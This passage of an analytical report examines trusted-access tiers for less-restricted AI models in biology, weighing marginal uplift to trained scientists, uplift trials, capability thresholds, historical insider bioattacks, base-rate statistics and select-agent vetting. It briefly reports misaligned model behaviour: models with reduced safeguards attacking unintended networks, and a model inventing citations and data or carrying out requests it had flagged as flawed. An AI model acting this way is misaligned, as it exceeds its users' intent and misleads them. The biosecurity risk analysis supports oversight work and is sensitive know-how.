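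The rules that protect accounts would work almost unchanged for scientists. A laboratory can use hardware keys as easily as a bank can, and a limit of 25 or 75 users would force an institute to decide which scientists need the tier. Anthropic requires Defense Access members to replace their software access keys at least every seven days, and will stop accepting such keys in that tier from 15 December 2026. Weekly replacement would have forced the criminals in the three-week theft described earlier to steal a new key at least twice.

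Permission is harder to transfer to biology. In security, the owner or operator of the system a tester wants to attack can authorise the test in writing. Without that authorisation, the same request is criminal. Nobody owns a virus species in this sense, so Brandt cannot get an owner's permission. Her closest equivalent is her institution's approval of the experiment, which can't show that she will follow the plan.

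Security has no general equivalent of a laboratory licence, so Anthropic has to piece together certificates, public credits and client references. Biology has an advantage here, at least for scientists whose work requires federal registration. But security professionals can build a record of reporting serious flaws to software makers when they could have sold them. Such a record is some evidence of character, although someone who has reported many flaws could still sell the next one. A virologist's publications show skill and experience but seldom record a comparable choice.

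The strongest argument for opening security tiers quickly is that defenders can repair what they find. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find a serious flaw in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages, and Google fixed it. Once people install the repair, attackers who knew about the flaw can no longer use it against them. This benefit depends on repairs keeping pace with discoveries, and Anthropic says that checking, reporting and fixing flaws has become the bottleneck.

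Nobody can repair human bodies this way. If a model helps Brandt understand how a virus might become more dangerous, people remain vulnerable until someone has developed, tested, manufactured and distributed a vaccine. A head start is still useful to biologists, but turning it into protection takes longer, and an attacker may be able to act before the vaccine is ready.

This difference should affect how fast a company admits people. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need advanced security capabilities, and a two-day review makes sense when delay leaves their systems exposed. Far fewer scientists need help with dangerous pathogens, and admitting the wrong one could cause irreversible harm. A company can therefore reasonably spend weeks reviewing each application to a biology tier.

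Security work also leaves more digital traces than biology does. An intruder acts on computers that may record each step, and when a model carries out the operation itself, the record can include its commands. A biologist can take an answer to the laboratory bench, where the AI company can't see what happens. But traces help only if someone keeps and examines them, and Williams stole for three years at a company full of security experts. Anthropic requires members of its security programme to let it retain their data, except for organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos. In those cases it loses much of the monitoring advantage that security work has over biology.

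Giving users only finished results would work for part of biology. In Claude Security, a tool that scans a customer's code, Mythos returns a list of flaws and suggested repairs without letting the user prompt it directly. A company could build a similar tool to find errors in Brandt's trial data or vaccine production records. For molecular design, the method offers much less protection, because the finished design may be what an attacker wants.

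Misalignment, in which a model pursues something its user did not intend, is a greater risk in security than in biology. In biology, a person usually still has to carry out the experiment, and can stop if the model's plan looks wrong. OpenAI warns that models with reduced safeguards can cause harm through misalignment as well as misuse, and advises members to run them in isolated environments and watch what they do. Otherwise, an honest penetration tester could start a model on one network and find that it had attacked another.

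Scientists' motives may also differ from those of security professionals. SecurityWeek says Williams's apparent buyer was Operation Zero, a Russian company that offers tens of millions of dollars for exploits against Android phones and iPhones. A virologist in financial trouble has no such public market, although a state might secretly pay for help. Cases of security professionals selling their access could therefore overstate how often scientists would do the same, and they provide little evidence about a scientist who wants to cause mass harm.

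## Estimating what fuller access adds for a trained scientist

Brandt already has a doctorate, a laboratory and colleagues, and she can use the published literature and the public AI models. If she decided to do harm, her approved account would matter only for what it added to these. This addition is the tier's marginal uplift, the difference between what the same person could do with and without the tier.

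Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues wrote in *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) that anyone assessing a model's biological risk should consider how far it goes beyond existing tools such as search engines. For a trusted-access tier, the comparison also has to include the public model, which rejected applicants can still use.

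The estimate depends heavily on what fuller access is compared with. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes trials in which people had two days to plan how to obtain a biological weapon. Participants with only the internet scored 25%, while those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. But participants with the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, so the Opus 4 score was only 1.5 times theirs. The margins of error for the two models overlap, and every participant's plan contained critical failures.

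Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026*, which includes five cases of possible misuse by scientists, measures uplift by speed, scale and depth. A month earlier, Anthropic had described significant uplift more narrowly, as giving people capabilities they "could not find anywhere else". That description suits novices better than experts. Brandt could eventually work out much of what a model tells her, so her main gain may be speed.

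### Why research gains are a poor guide to misuse

A tier can help Brandt greatly in her research while adding little to what she could do as an attacker. She runs many projects, and a model that saves a week of reading and data analysis on each will save her months over a few years. An attack is a single project that fails if any essential step fails. Faster reading would not solve her problem if she couldn't obtain a material or get an experiment to work.

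A model can also help a scientist much more with an attack than with her honest work. Suppose she lacks one piece of knowledge from a neighbouring field. In her vaccine work she would email a specialist, so the model saves her a few days. If she were planning an attack, that email might lead the specialist to suspect and report her, and asking the model instead would avoid that risk. A company therefore can't estimate the insider risk of a tier from the hours its honest members save.

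### Tests of knowledge

SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety developed the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory methods and experiments that have gone wrong but excludes explicitly hazardous material. Human experts averaged 22.1%, even though, according to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), they were answering questions in their own specialities. Mythos 5 scored 56%, according to Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026).

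Mythos beat the experts by 34 percentage points. But Opus 4.8, which answered Fable's blocked requests at the time, scored 47% on the same test. On this kind of question, vetted access to Mythos would have added about 9 points to what Opus could do with its own safeguards off. Other companies' models also score well. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam scored 52%, tying with DeepSeek V4 Pro for third among 13 models. On a related test about human pathogens, all the models scored between 48% and 61%, while experts scored 31%.

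Virologists can repeat a failed experiment or ask a colleague for help, but a written test measures neither ability. These scores therefore don't show that the models are better virologists than the people they outscored.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet across eight sets of computer-based tasks (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). Four of the sets also had results from experts who used only the internet, and the novices with AI beat those experts on three.

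The study doesn't measure how much AI would have helped the experts, because they worked without it. But the models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting as much from the models as they could have. Someone who knew what to ask and could recognise a good answer might get more.

### Trials with trained scientists

Early trials found little benefit from AI access for experts. Pannu and colleagues describe a study in which experts with GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored higher on all five measures of attack planning than experts without it, but the differences were not statistically significant. They warn against using such small studies to judge later models.

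Anthropic's February and June publications describe four newer exercises with people who had doctorates or similar expertise.

| Exercise and model | Participants | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology planning, Opus 4.6 | PhD-level experts | None reported | 5.6 critical failures on average; Anthropic's criterion for ruling out its higher danger level was 1.8 or more |
| Chemical weapons planning, Mythos 5 | Ten PhD chemists, seven of them with the model | Three chemists with only the internet | Moderate uplift, and a clear advantage over the internet-only group |
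| Biological attack scenarios, Mythos 5 | Five teams, each with a biologist, an operations expert and a skilled AI user | None reported | Teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but every plan had critical gaps |
| Crop protection, Mythos 5 | Six PhD biologists, each paired with an AI expert | Plant-disease specialists against general microbiologists, all with the model | Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams |

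The crop exercise gave Anthropic its strongest evidence that a model might replace rare expertise. Six teams had 16 hours to design a defence against an invented crop disease. Generalists took the top two places, although two of the specialists were world-leading experts. But with only six teams, the generalists would have taken those places by luck one time in five even if all the teams had been equally good.

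Expert graders estimated that the same plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, with an average of 72.5. That average would imply that the model made the teams about 36 times faster. Nobody did the task without AI, so this speed-up is based on the graders' opinion.

The chemistry trial did have a group without AI, but it included only three people, so one unusually weak chemist could have changed the result. Anthropic also classes these chemists as non-experts, despite their doctorates, and found that the model could do more for users with more scientific expertise. This is some evidence that vetting selects for the people best able to use the help.

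Participants and reviewers found many of the same faults in both fields. Mythos 5 made arithmetic errors, invented citations and data, and produced optimistic plans that reviewers repeatedly made it revise. It sometimes identified a flaw in a request but carried out the request anyway. Trained scientists can catch many of these errors, so the faults protect better against novices than against insiders. They still offer some protection against insiders, because even the teams with a biologist produced plans with critical gaps.

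### Evidence from the laboratory

All these exercises ended with a written answer or plan. Anthropic says it could not test whether the biological designs its model produced before launch would work.

Researchers have begun to run trials in real laboratories, but with novices. In 2024 Anthropic gave eight people basic laboratory tasks. Some used Claude, and the others had only the internet. Anthropic saw no uplift from Claude. Both groups did surprisingly well, which may mean that the tasks were too easy to show a difference.

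*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a much more thorough trial, in which novices were randomly assigned to work on five laboratory tasks with AI or with only the internet, over 39 four-hour sessions. Like the smaller trial, this one can't show how much a model helps someone like Brandt, who already knows how to work in a laboratory.

Researchers could use the same design to test a tier. They would give half of a group of trained scientists the public model and the other half the less restricted one, then ask them all to do harmless laboratory work outside their own speciality. The difference between the groups' results would directly measure marginal uplift. None of the studies described here made that comparison, so companies must rely on judgement when deciding how dangerous a tier would be in the wrong hands.

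### How Anthropic judges its models

Anthropic bases its judgements on two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain a known type of weapon and use it, with the potential for catastrophic damage. It reaches the second, CB-2, which concerns novel weapons, if it can "functionally substitute" for the rare experts that even a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit.

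In June, Anthropic decided to treat Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, although it was not fully confident that the model had them. It judged that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, mainly because the model was weak at producing original ideas and recovering from serious errors, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It also concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" and could materially increase an expert team's chances of developing a novel weapon.

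Both conclusions can be true because a model can help scarce experts without being able to replace them, and CB-2 covers only models that can replace them. In February the threshold for novel weapons was lower and covered any model that could "significantly help" threat actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert support. Mythos 5, as Anthropic described it in June, would probably have crossed that earlier threshold.

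There is a reasonable case for the change, because a model that is useful to biologists in general will be of some use to dangerous ones, and a threshold that every good model crosses can't guide decisions. But the February wording is more relevant to someone designing an access tier. A malicious insider is already an expert, so she only needs a model that can help her, even if it couldn't replace her.

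These judgements also go out of date quickly. In February, Anthropic thought its best model at the time, Opus 4.6, could not yet provide uplift to well-resourced groups working on novel weapons. Four months later, it said Mythos 5 could. A company that estimated the marginal uplift of an access tier in February would have had to redo the estimate in June.

In September Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 also fell short of CB-2, "with some uncertainty". An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agreed with that judgment based on the public evidence, but criticised how Anthropic had reached it. The review noted that the human tests may have involved fewer than ten experts, and that only three had given feedback on chemical weapons. It also found no sign that Anthropic had asked anyone outside the company to check the conclusion.

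The reviewers suspected that one automated test, an RNA design task from Dyno Therapeutics, had understated Mythos's ability. They estimated that human participants had received 2 to 10 times as many resources as the model, measured by cost. If so, the model might do better for a user willing to spend more.

In its February report, Anthropic called it unlikely, "though not implausible", that an attacker would exploit a trusted user's exemption from the classifiers. It based this judgement on its vetting, monitoring and security requirements, not on a finding that the exemptions would add little. At the time, one large life-science company could have up to 10,000 exemptions.

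Anthropic's reasoning about jailbreaks suggests that fuller access could add a lot. Anthropic expects a non-expert to need detailed help over weeks or months, and in its limited testing most jailbreaks made the model's answers worse. An approved user gets the model's best answers for as long as the account stays open. An expert may need less help than a novice, but the access itself would not limit the help she could get.

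### Skill, materials and intent

The main argument for expecting little expert uplift is that lack of information is rarely what stops a trained scientist from building a weapon. Pannu and colleagues list other things an attacker would need, including sophisticated equipment, time, and tacit knowledge, which is practical know-how learned by doing. The attack-scenario trial gives this argument some support, because the teams reported the least help with acquiring and producing a weapon. On this view, an approved account would speed up Brandt's planning but would not remove the main obstacles to building a weapon.

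But several of these obstacles are much smaller for Brandt than for a novice, because she has practical skill and works in an equipped laboratory. Materials are also harder to control in biology than in nuclear weapons, where governments can restrict access to fissile material. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) makes this comparison, noting that biological threats start from things that are abundant in nature. A model can also save time, which is another item on the list.

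A virologist may be skilled at one kind of work and nearly a beginner at another, and a weapons project would probably require several kinds. Several of the specialists who tested Mythos 5 said it had done work they would otherwise have asked a consultant to do. If a model can fill such gaps, it could help an expert most where she is least skilled. How much it helps would depend on how well it can teach practical skills, and Anthropic acknowledges that experts disagree about how important tacit knowledge is.

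The sceptics' argument is therefore more convincing for work within a scientist's own speciality than for projects that cross several fields. This gives companies another reason to open subjects one at a time. A tier that opened only virology to Brandt would mostly help her with things she already knows. Adding toxicology and molecular design would make it more useful to her, but would also fill more of the gaps in her knowledge that might stop her from carrying out an attack.

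Intent also limits the risk, because almost all scientists have no wish to cause mass harm, and uplift does not make those scientists dangerous. Intent affects how likely an attack is, rather than how much a model would add to one. But the two may be connected. Someone with a grievance might drop the idea of an attack because it looked hopeless, then return to it after a model produced a confident plan. Mythos 5 tends to make optimistic plans, which could have this effect even if the plans would never work.

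## Estimating how often trusted insiders attack

To estimate how many of its approved scientists might attack, a company needs to know how many similar people there have been and how many of them attacked. Researchers have a rough count of past attacks, but no count of everyone who could have taken a dangerous culture from a laboratory over the past century. The number of past attacks also changes several-fold depending on who counts as similar to the approved scientists.

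### What the historical record contains

Carus (1998) tried to list every publicly reported case since 1900 in which someone illicitly used, acquired or threatened to use a biological agent. His working paper, *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes*, which he revised until 2001, lists 180 confirmed cases that did not involve governments. Of these, 137 were only threats or hoaxes. In another 10, the people involved showed interest in an agent but did not obtain one. They obtained an agent in the remaining 33 cases and used it in 21 of those.

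The perpetrators had medical or scientific training in 23 of the 180 cases, including 16 that involved a doctor or a PhD microbiologist. In 36 cases they had no known training. Carus could not tell whether they had training in the other 121, but most of those were anthrax threats that probably came from untrained people. Training made a large difference to what people achieved. In the 36 cases with no known training, he found evidence that the perpetrators obtained an agent in only six cases and used it in one.

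Mitsuru Suzuki, one of the trained attackers, was a doctor and bacteriologist at Chiba University Hospital in Japan. Police arrested him in April 1966 for infecting four colleagues, then linked him to typhoid and dysentery outbreaks over the previous 16 months. He had stolen some of his cultures from Japan's National Institute of Health, where he was a trainee. His victims included colleagues, patients and his own relatives, and prosecutors eventually charged him with infecting 66 people. Suzuki, who was unpaid, said he resented the seniority system in Japanese medicine. Prosecutors thought he also wanted typhoid cases for his dissertation.

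In 1996 Diane Thompson, a 25-year-old technician in a Dallas hospital laboratory, made twelve people ill, most of them her co-workers, with bacteria from the laboratory's collection. Four were admitted to hospital, another five went to emergency rooms, and all twelve survived. Investigators later learned that a boyfriend who had tried to leave her had suffered similar symptoms a year earlier, and that she had apparently falsified his test results. A court sentenced her to 20 years in prison.

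These two are insiders on any definition. Other cases are harder to place.

| Case | Position | Source of access | Victims | Apparent motive | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suzuki, Japan, 1964–66 | Hospital doctor | Institute where he trained, and a patient | 66 people, according to the charges | Resentment, research | Insider |
| Thompson, US, 1995–96 | Laboratory technician | Employer's collection | Boyfriend, then 12 others | Failed relationship; unclear for the others | Insider |
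| Eric Kranz, Canada, 1970 | Graduate student | University's collection | Four former housemates | Quarrel over rent | Insider |
| Richard Schmidt, US, 1994 | Doctor | A patient's blood | Former lover | End of an affair | Insider |
| Kikuko Hirose, Japan, 1939 | Doctor | Research institute, apparently as a legitimate customer | Former husband and 11 others, one of whom died | Divorce | Borderline |
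| Taranath Bhatacharya, India, 1933 | Doctor trained in bacteriology | Research institute, after repeated failures | One man, who died | Helping the victim's half-brother in an inheritance dispute | Trained outsider |
| Debora Green, US, 1995 | Cancer doctor | None through her work | Husband | Failing marriage | Trained outsider |
| Rajneeshee cult, US, 1984 | Nurse and laboratory technician | Cult's own licensed laboratory | About 751 people | Keeping voters away from an election | Institution with a hidden purpose |

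### How the count changes with the definition

The narrowest definition of an insider is someone who steals a biological agent from a laboratory where they work or train. Carus found only four thefts, almost all by people with legitimate access, and the clear examples are Suzuki, Thompson and Kranz. A broader definition includes health workers who misused a patient's blood or a medical drug. That adds three people, for a total of six: Schmidt; a hospital technician whom prosecutors accused of infecting his own son; and Arnfinn Nesset, who ran a Norwegian nursing home and murdered 22 patients. Doctors who obtained cultures or toxins from research institutes bring the total to at least nine. Counting every case with a trained perpetrator gives 23.

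A laboratory would probably choose one of the narrower definitions, because it wants to know which of its staff might steal from it. The broad count is more relevant to an AI company, which is closer to a supplier deciding whom to serve and needs to know which past attackers would have passed its checks. Green took nothing from her workplace, but a scheme that admitted hospital doctors might have approved her. The Rajneeshees could have shown a genuine state certificate for their laboratory. However, many of the people in the broad count did not need a model's help.

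The historical record is less useful for estimating how many impostors might apply. The nearest cases are customers whose stated purpose is open to doubt, such as Larry Wayne Harris, who bought plague bacteria and said he needed them for medical research. People seldom pretend to be someone else when they can buy what they want, and Carus concluded that obtaining agents had usually been fairly easy. A trusted-access tier creates a barrier that gives people a reason to pretend, so its operators should expect more impostors than the record suggests.

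### What the attackers wanted

Most of the trained attackers wanted to hurt particular people. Of the 23 cases involving training, Carus classed 17 as ordinary crimes and only four as terrorism. He recorded mass murder as an aim only among the terrorist groups. These doctors and technicians show that a professional qualification does not guarantee good character, but their cases are weak evidence about how often scientists try to kill large numbers of strangers.

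Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas, did want to kill large numbers of people, as part of a plan to seize control of the country. Its members included skilled scientists, some trained in microbiology. The cult itself organised the attack, so its members were not insiders in the way Suzuki was. If such a group applied for trusted access through a laboratory it owned, it would pose the same problem for vetting as Biopreparat.

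Aum also tried to use biological weapons, but Carus found no evidence that it produced any pathogen or toxin. Its chemical attack succeeded, so a company should not assume that one base rate fits both chemistry and biology. Carus's list covers living organisms and the poisons they produce, but not man-made chemical weapons. It would omit a chemist who misused an employer's synthetic compounds, so the number of trained insiders who have attacked with chemicals could be much larger than these cases suggest.

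### What nuclear security adds

Other industries have studied insiders for longer. Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, report that insiders carried out or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. In 1992, for example, Leonid Smirnov stole 1.5 kilograms of weapons-usable uranium from the Russian site where he had been a trusted employee for many years. A US study found 32 possibly deliberate acts of damage at nuclear reactors and construction sites between 1974 and 1980, and attributed most of them to insiders.

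These figures measure the share of thefts that involved insiders, not the share of insiders who stole, so they don't show that nuclear workers are dangerous. If a fence keeps everyone else out, insiders will commit nearly all the thefts even if only one worker in a million ever steals. Similarly, in an AI access tier with good account security, approved users would be responsible for almost all the misuse, however rare it was.

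Bunn and Sagan describe serious insider problems as relatively rare but give no rate per worker. Nobody can calculate a rate from the 32 acts of damage either, because the study counted the 24 sites where they occurred but not the workers at the sites where nothing happened.

The nuclear cases resemble the laboratory ones in motive. Bunn and Sagan think that many saboteurs wanted to send management a message, not to release radioactivity. One of them set off explosives at a South African reactor in 1982, before it began operating. Suzuki likewise resented his superiors, and in both cases a grievance led to serious harm without any apparent wish for a catastrophe.

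In a database of crimes at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry, guards committed 41% of insider thefts, and about 10% of the crimes involved conspiracies. An AI company estimating insider risk should therefore count the administrators who manage scientists' accounts and its own staff who set the safeguards, as well as the scientists. It should also allow for attacks by several approved people working together, because these can defeat controls that rely on colleagues noticing each other's misconduct.

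### Calculating an upper limit

A company that doesn't know the attack rate for scientists can still estimate how high it could be if no attacks have been seen. Suppose that 10,000 people had clearance to work with dangerous pathogens for 20 years and none of them attacked. That is 200,000 person-years of access (10,000 people times 20 years).

If each person has the same small chance of attacking each year, and one attack does not make another more likely, the chance of seeing no attacks in *N* person-years is *e*<sup>−*rN*</sup>, where *r* is the yearly rate per person and *e* is about 2.718. Statisticians commonly reject a rate if it would produce a result like the one they observed less than 5% of the time. The chance of no attacks falls to 5% when *rN* is about 3, so when no attacks have been seen, the upper limit on the rate is about 3/*N*.

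In this example the limit is 3 in 200,000, or one attack for every 67,000 person-years. At that limit, an AI tier with 50,000 verified users would average 0.75 attacks a year, or three every four years. The true rate could still be close to zero, but a clean record of this length can't rule out any rate below 0.75 attacks a year.

Real numbers can replace part of the example. The Federal Select Agent Program, which began in 2003 and regulates work with the most dangerous pathogens and toxins in the United States, had 8,902 people approved for access at the end of 2024. If that number had been the same for 20 years, it would add up to about 178,000 person-years of access. The actual total may differ, because one year's headcount does not show how many people had access in other years.

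The zero is also an assumption. The Federal Select Agent Program says that since 2003 it has had no reports of illness or death among the general public from work with these agents in the laboratories it regulates. This would cover accidents, but it does not clearly establish that no approved person has ever attacked anyone. In 2024 the programme also notified the FBI of 14 matters for potential investigation. It does not say what they involved, and most may have had nothing to do with an attack.

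If the true number of attacks is zero, the upper limit on the attack rate is about one for every 59,000 person-years. The companies have not published how many verified users their life-science tiers have. The nearest figure comes from Anthropic, which said one large company could have 10,000 exemptions from its classifiers. The table applies the limit to a tier of that size, and to a smaller and a larger one. It also gives a less pessimistic benchmark, the rate at which there would be an even chance of seeing no attacks.

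| Verified users | Upper limit (95%) | Rate with an even chance of a clean record |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | One attack in 59 years | One attack in 257 years |
| 10,000 | One attack in 6 years | One attack in 26 years |
| 50,000 | One attack in 14 months | One attack in 5 years |

Both columns use the same record and differ only in how cautious one chooses to be. A company that called either figure "the insider risk" would overstate what it knows.

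### How sensitive the result is

The choice of start year can change these estimates a good deal. Starting the count in 2003 leaves out the 2001 anthrax letters, which Bunn and Sagan think a US Army scientist probably sent. If the same 178,000 person-years had included one attack, the upper limit for a tier of 10,000 would rise from one attack in about 6 years to one in just under 4, and the best single estimate would rise from zero to one in 18 years.

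Researchers would need three million person-years without an attack to show, with the same confidence, that a tier of 10,000 people would suffer no more than one attack a century. The select-agent laboratories would take more than 330 years to accumulate that many at their current headcount, so waiting for more evidence from them is impractical.

A larger group of people would give a tighter limit, but nobody knows how large that group is. Suppose, as an invented example, that a million people worldwide had access to dangerous cultures in each of the 40 years to 2000, and that the three clear laboratory thefts were only a tenth of the real number. The rate would then be about one attack per 1.3 million person-years, and a tier of 10,000 could expect one attack in roughly 130 years. That rate is less than a twentieth of the upper limit from the select-agent figures. Most of those million people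 would have had less dangerous material than select-agent workers do, but the example shows how much of the estimated risk may come from having too little data.

### Attacks that nobody noticed

All these estimates depend on attacks coming to light. Carus calls his list "clearly incomplete", and some of his cases show why. Suzuki's hospital discovered what he was doing more than a year before his arrest and kept quiet to protect the university's reputation. The official investigation began only after the health ministry received an anonymous tip. The first official account of the Rajneeshee attack appeared 13 years later.

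Some attackers have counted on going undetected. Tei-Sabro Takahashi, a Japanese doctor, infected 17 people with typhoid in the 1930s, and three of them died. He reportedly told the authorities that he had expected nobody to notice. Typhoid was common in Japan at the time, and other doctors might have misdiagnosed it.

Carus could also easily have missed cases reported in other languages. Of the 180 cases he found, 147 took place in North America, and he learned about two of the Japanese cases from a legal scholar's unpublished articles. The 1990s accounted for 153 of the cases. He saw this as a sign of growing interest in biological weapons, but recent cases are also easier to find.

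A company can correct for this by guessing what share of attacks go undetected. If half do, the upper limit doubles, so a tier of 10,000 could have up to one attack every 3 years. The correction should be much smaller for mass-casualty attacks. Investigators might mistake a dozen cases of food poisoning for an accident, but they would look very hard for the source of an outbreak that killed thousands, even if they never proved who caused it.

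### Whether laboratory workers resemble AI users

Even an exact attack rate for select-agent workers would describe people under strict controls, including locks, inspections and colleagues who know what they are working on. Some of them may have considered an attack and decided against it because they expected to be caught. An AI user who works alone at home has fewer reasons to fear being caught, so the same person might be more dangerous with an AI account than in a registered laboratory.

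The background check alone probably does not explain these workers' good record. In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program granted 4,210 approvals, including renewals, and barred 18 people. The program had refused 17 people the year before (Federal Select Agent Program, 2024). A check that turns away so few applicants can't have removed many future attackers, unless it also discourages dangerous people from applying. An AI company that copied the check without the other controls should not expect the same results.

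The difference in access points the other way. Suzuki and Thompson stole material that was already harmful and needed little more than a chance to use it on people nearby. Brandt's AI account would give her information but no virus, so a thousand AI users might complete fewer attacks than a thousand people with keys to a pathogen freezer.

Trusted AI access might also lead to more attempts. Stealing a culture is a serious step that can leave evidence, as in Dallas, where investigators found that some of the laboratory's supply was apparently missing. Asking a model a question takes a few seconds, and the user can drop the idea afterwards. Many people who would never steal a culture might ask such a question out of anger or curiosity. A company should therefore count suspicious requests, serious preparation and completed attacks separately, because the rate of one could be thousands of times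 higher than that of another.

Even a correct rate of attacks by approved users would overstate the harm the tier causes, because it would include people who would have attacked anyway and gained nothing from the account. None of the attackers in the table above had an AI model, and several would have had little use for one. If one attack in ten depended on fuller access, the upper limit on attacks caused by a tier of 10,000 users would fall from one in 6 years to one in 59. That fraction depends on expert uplift.

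AI companies could improve these estimates faster than laboratories can. A tier with 50,000 users would accumulate 178,000 person-years in less than four years, and the company would have a record of what those users asked. If companies published the number of verified users, how long each had held access, and how many cases of misuse they had confirmed, outsiders could calculate a misuse rate for the account holders themselves. Outsiders would also need to know how companies looked for misuse, because the number of confirmed cases depends on how thoroughly they check.

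## Checking applicants at entry: the select-agent rules

In May 1995, police in Ohio arrested Larry Wayne Harris, who had bought plague bacteria by post. Harris inspected wells and tanks for a food-testing laboratory, and his only certificate was for testing drinking water for bacteria. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Man Arrested in Probe of Illegal Shipment of Plague Bacteria*, police alleged that he had falsely claimed to own a laboratory, and his employer said he had used its certification without permission. The seller was the American Type Culture Collection, a non-profit that supplies microbes to researchers around the world. Its vice-president said Harris had presented himself as a qualified microbiologist.

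Harris got the bacteria by using an institution's reputation, and an impostor might get trusted AI access the same way. The seller accepted his paperwork, but one of its telephone operators became suspicious and alerted the authorities. Three vials were found in the glove compartment of his car, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Community Infected by Germ-Warfare Fears* (1998), and officers found homemade explosives at his house. Harris claimed he was trying to prevent germ warfare.

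Prosecutors charged him with receiving stolen property, which carried at most 18 months in jail. They had few better options because federal law did not yet make it a crime to keep plague bacteria without registering.

Congress closed this gap in three steps. The Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996 led to rules under which laboratories had to register before they sent or received listed agents. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 made it a crime for certain "restricted persons" to possess those agents, punishable by up to ten years in prison, according to a report by the U.S. Congress. In 2002, Congress made it a crime for anyone to possess them without registering. Someone in Harris's position could now face up to five years in prison just for having the vials, according to PolicyRisk's *Possession by Restricted Persons*.

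The 2002 law also covered scientists already working with these agents. The CDC, the US public health agency, phased in the requirements to avoid disrupting existing research, and gave these scientists until November 2003 to undergo the FBI's security risk assessment. The government later let people work on provisional approvals while their checks were unfinished, according to the Federal Register's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2005). An AI company that tightens the checks on an existing tier must also choose between interrupting honest users and letting unchecked ones keep their access. It has less reason to be lenient, because suspending an account for a week would not ruin an experiment.

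### How an institution registers

If Brandt's institute wants to work with a virus on the list, it applies to the CDC or to the Department of Agriculture's animal and plant health service, which jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program. On the form, the institute states which agents it wants, what work it will do, where, and who will have access. Officials inspect the site before they issue a certificate.

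Under the current rules in eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins*, the certificate covers one location and specific agents and activities, and it lasts no more than three years. The institute needs approval before changing any of these.

Scientists change their plans often. In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program approved 960 amendments that needed its review, or about four for each registered institution. More than 80% of them added, altered or removed a description of the work. An AI company that approves projects one at a time should expect similarly frequent requests. If it answers slowly, scientists will be tempted to describe their work so broadly that they never have to ask again.

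A few kinds of experiment need separate permission, even at a registered institution. The programme received two such requests in 2024 and approved both. AI companies could also require separate permission for the most sensitive subjects, which they now tend to either open to everyone in a tier or close to everyone. With so few requests, experts would have time to examine each one properly.

Brandt's institute can also ask the government to exclude her vaccine strain from the rules if it is too weak to pose a severe threat. The exclusion ends if anyone restores or increases the strain's ability to cause disease.

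Every institution must name a Responsible Official, who has the authority to make staff follow the rules and must pass the FBI check. The official must do the job on site, not by telephone or video. The official inspects each registered laboratory space every year and makes sure staff know how to report concerns anonymously to government inspectors. If the official leaves, the institution must tell the government immediately, and can keep working with the agents only if it appoints another approved person.

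OpenAI also asks an institution to name someone to oversee its access, but the select-agent rules add two useful protections. The official has been through the same check as the scientists, and staff who distrust the official can complain to someone outside the institution. An outside route would have been valuable at Trenchant, where Peter Williams was in charge while he was stealing. But few people use it. The programme reports one complaint in 2024 and no more than five in any year since 2015.

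The institute then decides who has a legitimate need to handle the virus and sends their details to the government. The rules define access as possession of an agent or "the ability to gain possession" of it, so a technician who holds a key to the freezer needs approval even if she never opens it. If applied to AI accounts, this definition would cover both Brandt and the administrator who can add users or reset her password.

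Before a supplier can ship the virus to the institute, the programme has to authorise the transfer. It approved 231 transfers in 2024. This rule addresses the Harris case most directly, because the seller no longer has to judge whether a customer's certificate is real. The government already knows which institutions may receive the agent, and those institutions request transfers through its secure online system. AI companies have nothing similar to consult, so they still depend heavily on documents applicants supply.

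### What the FBI check can see

The security risk assessment is only an electronic records check, which the FBI runs to find out whether the applicant falls into any of the categories of restricted person that Congress set in law. The programme must refuse anyone who does. The 18 people it refused in 2024 fell into five categories.

| Ground for refusal | People |
|---|---|
| In the United States illegally or unlawfully | 7 |
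| Convicted of a crime punishable by more than a year in prison | 6 |
| Unlawful user of a controlled drug | 3 |
| Formal legal finding of mental incapacity | 1 |
| Under indictment for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison | 1 |

These grounds are general signs of unreliability or illegality, and none concerns an interest in weapons. The most common, immigration status, is a weak predictor of whether a scientist would attack anyone. The advantage of these grounds is that officials can apply them consistently. A person either has a relevant conviction or does not, so Brandt's politics or manner should not affect the result. Her nationality could affect it, because the law also bars nationals of countries that the United States designates as state sponsors of terrorism, unless they are permanent US residents.

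The government may also refuse someone outside these categories if a federal law-enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects them of a terrorist crime, of working for a foreign power, or of knowing involvement with an organisation that engages in terrorism or intentional violence. It may also refuse someone when this is necessary to protect public health and safety. These powers depend on an agency already having suspicions, and an agency is unlikely to suspect a scientist who has told nobody about a plan.

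Harris told his employer that he belonged to white separatist groups, but extreme opinions alone do not make someone a restricted person. If he had had a clean record and a job at a registered laboratory, the decision would probably have fallen under these discretionary powers and depended on whether a federal agency considered one of his groups violent and knew that he was involved.

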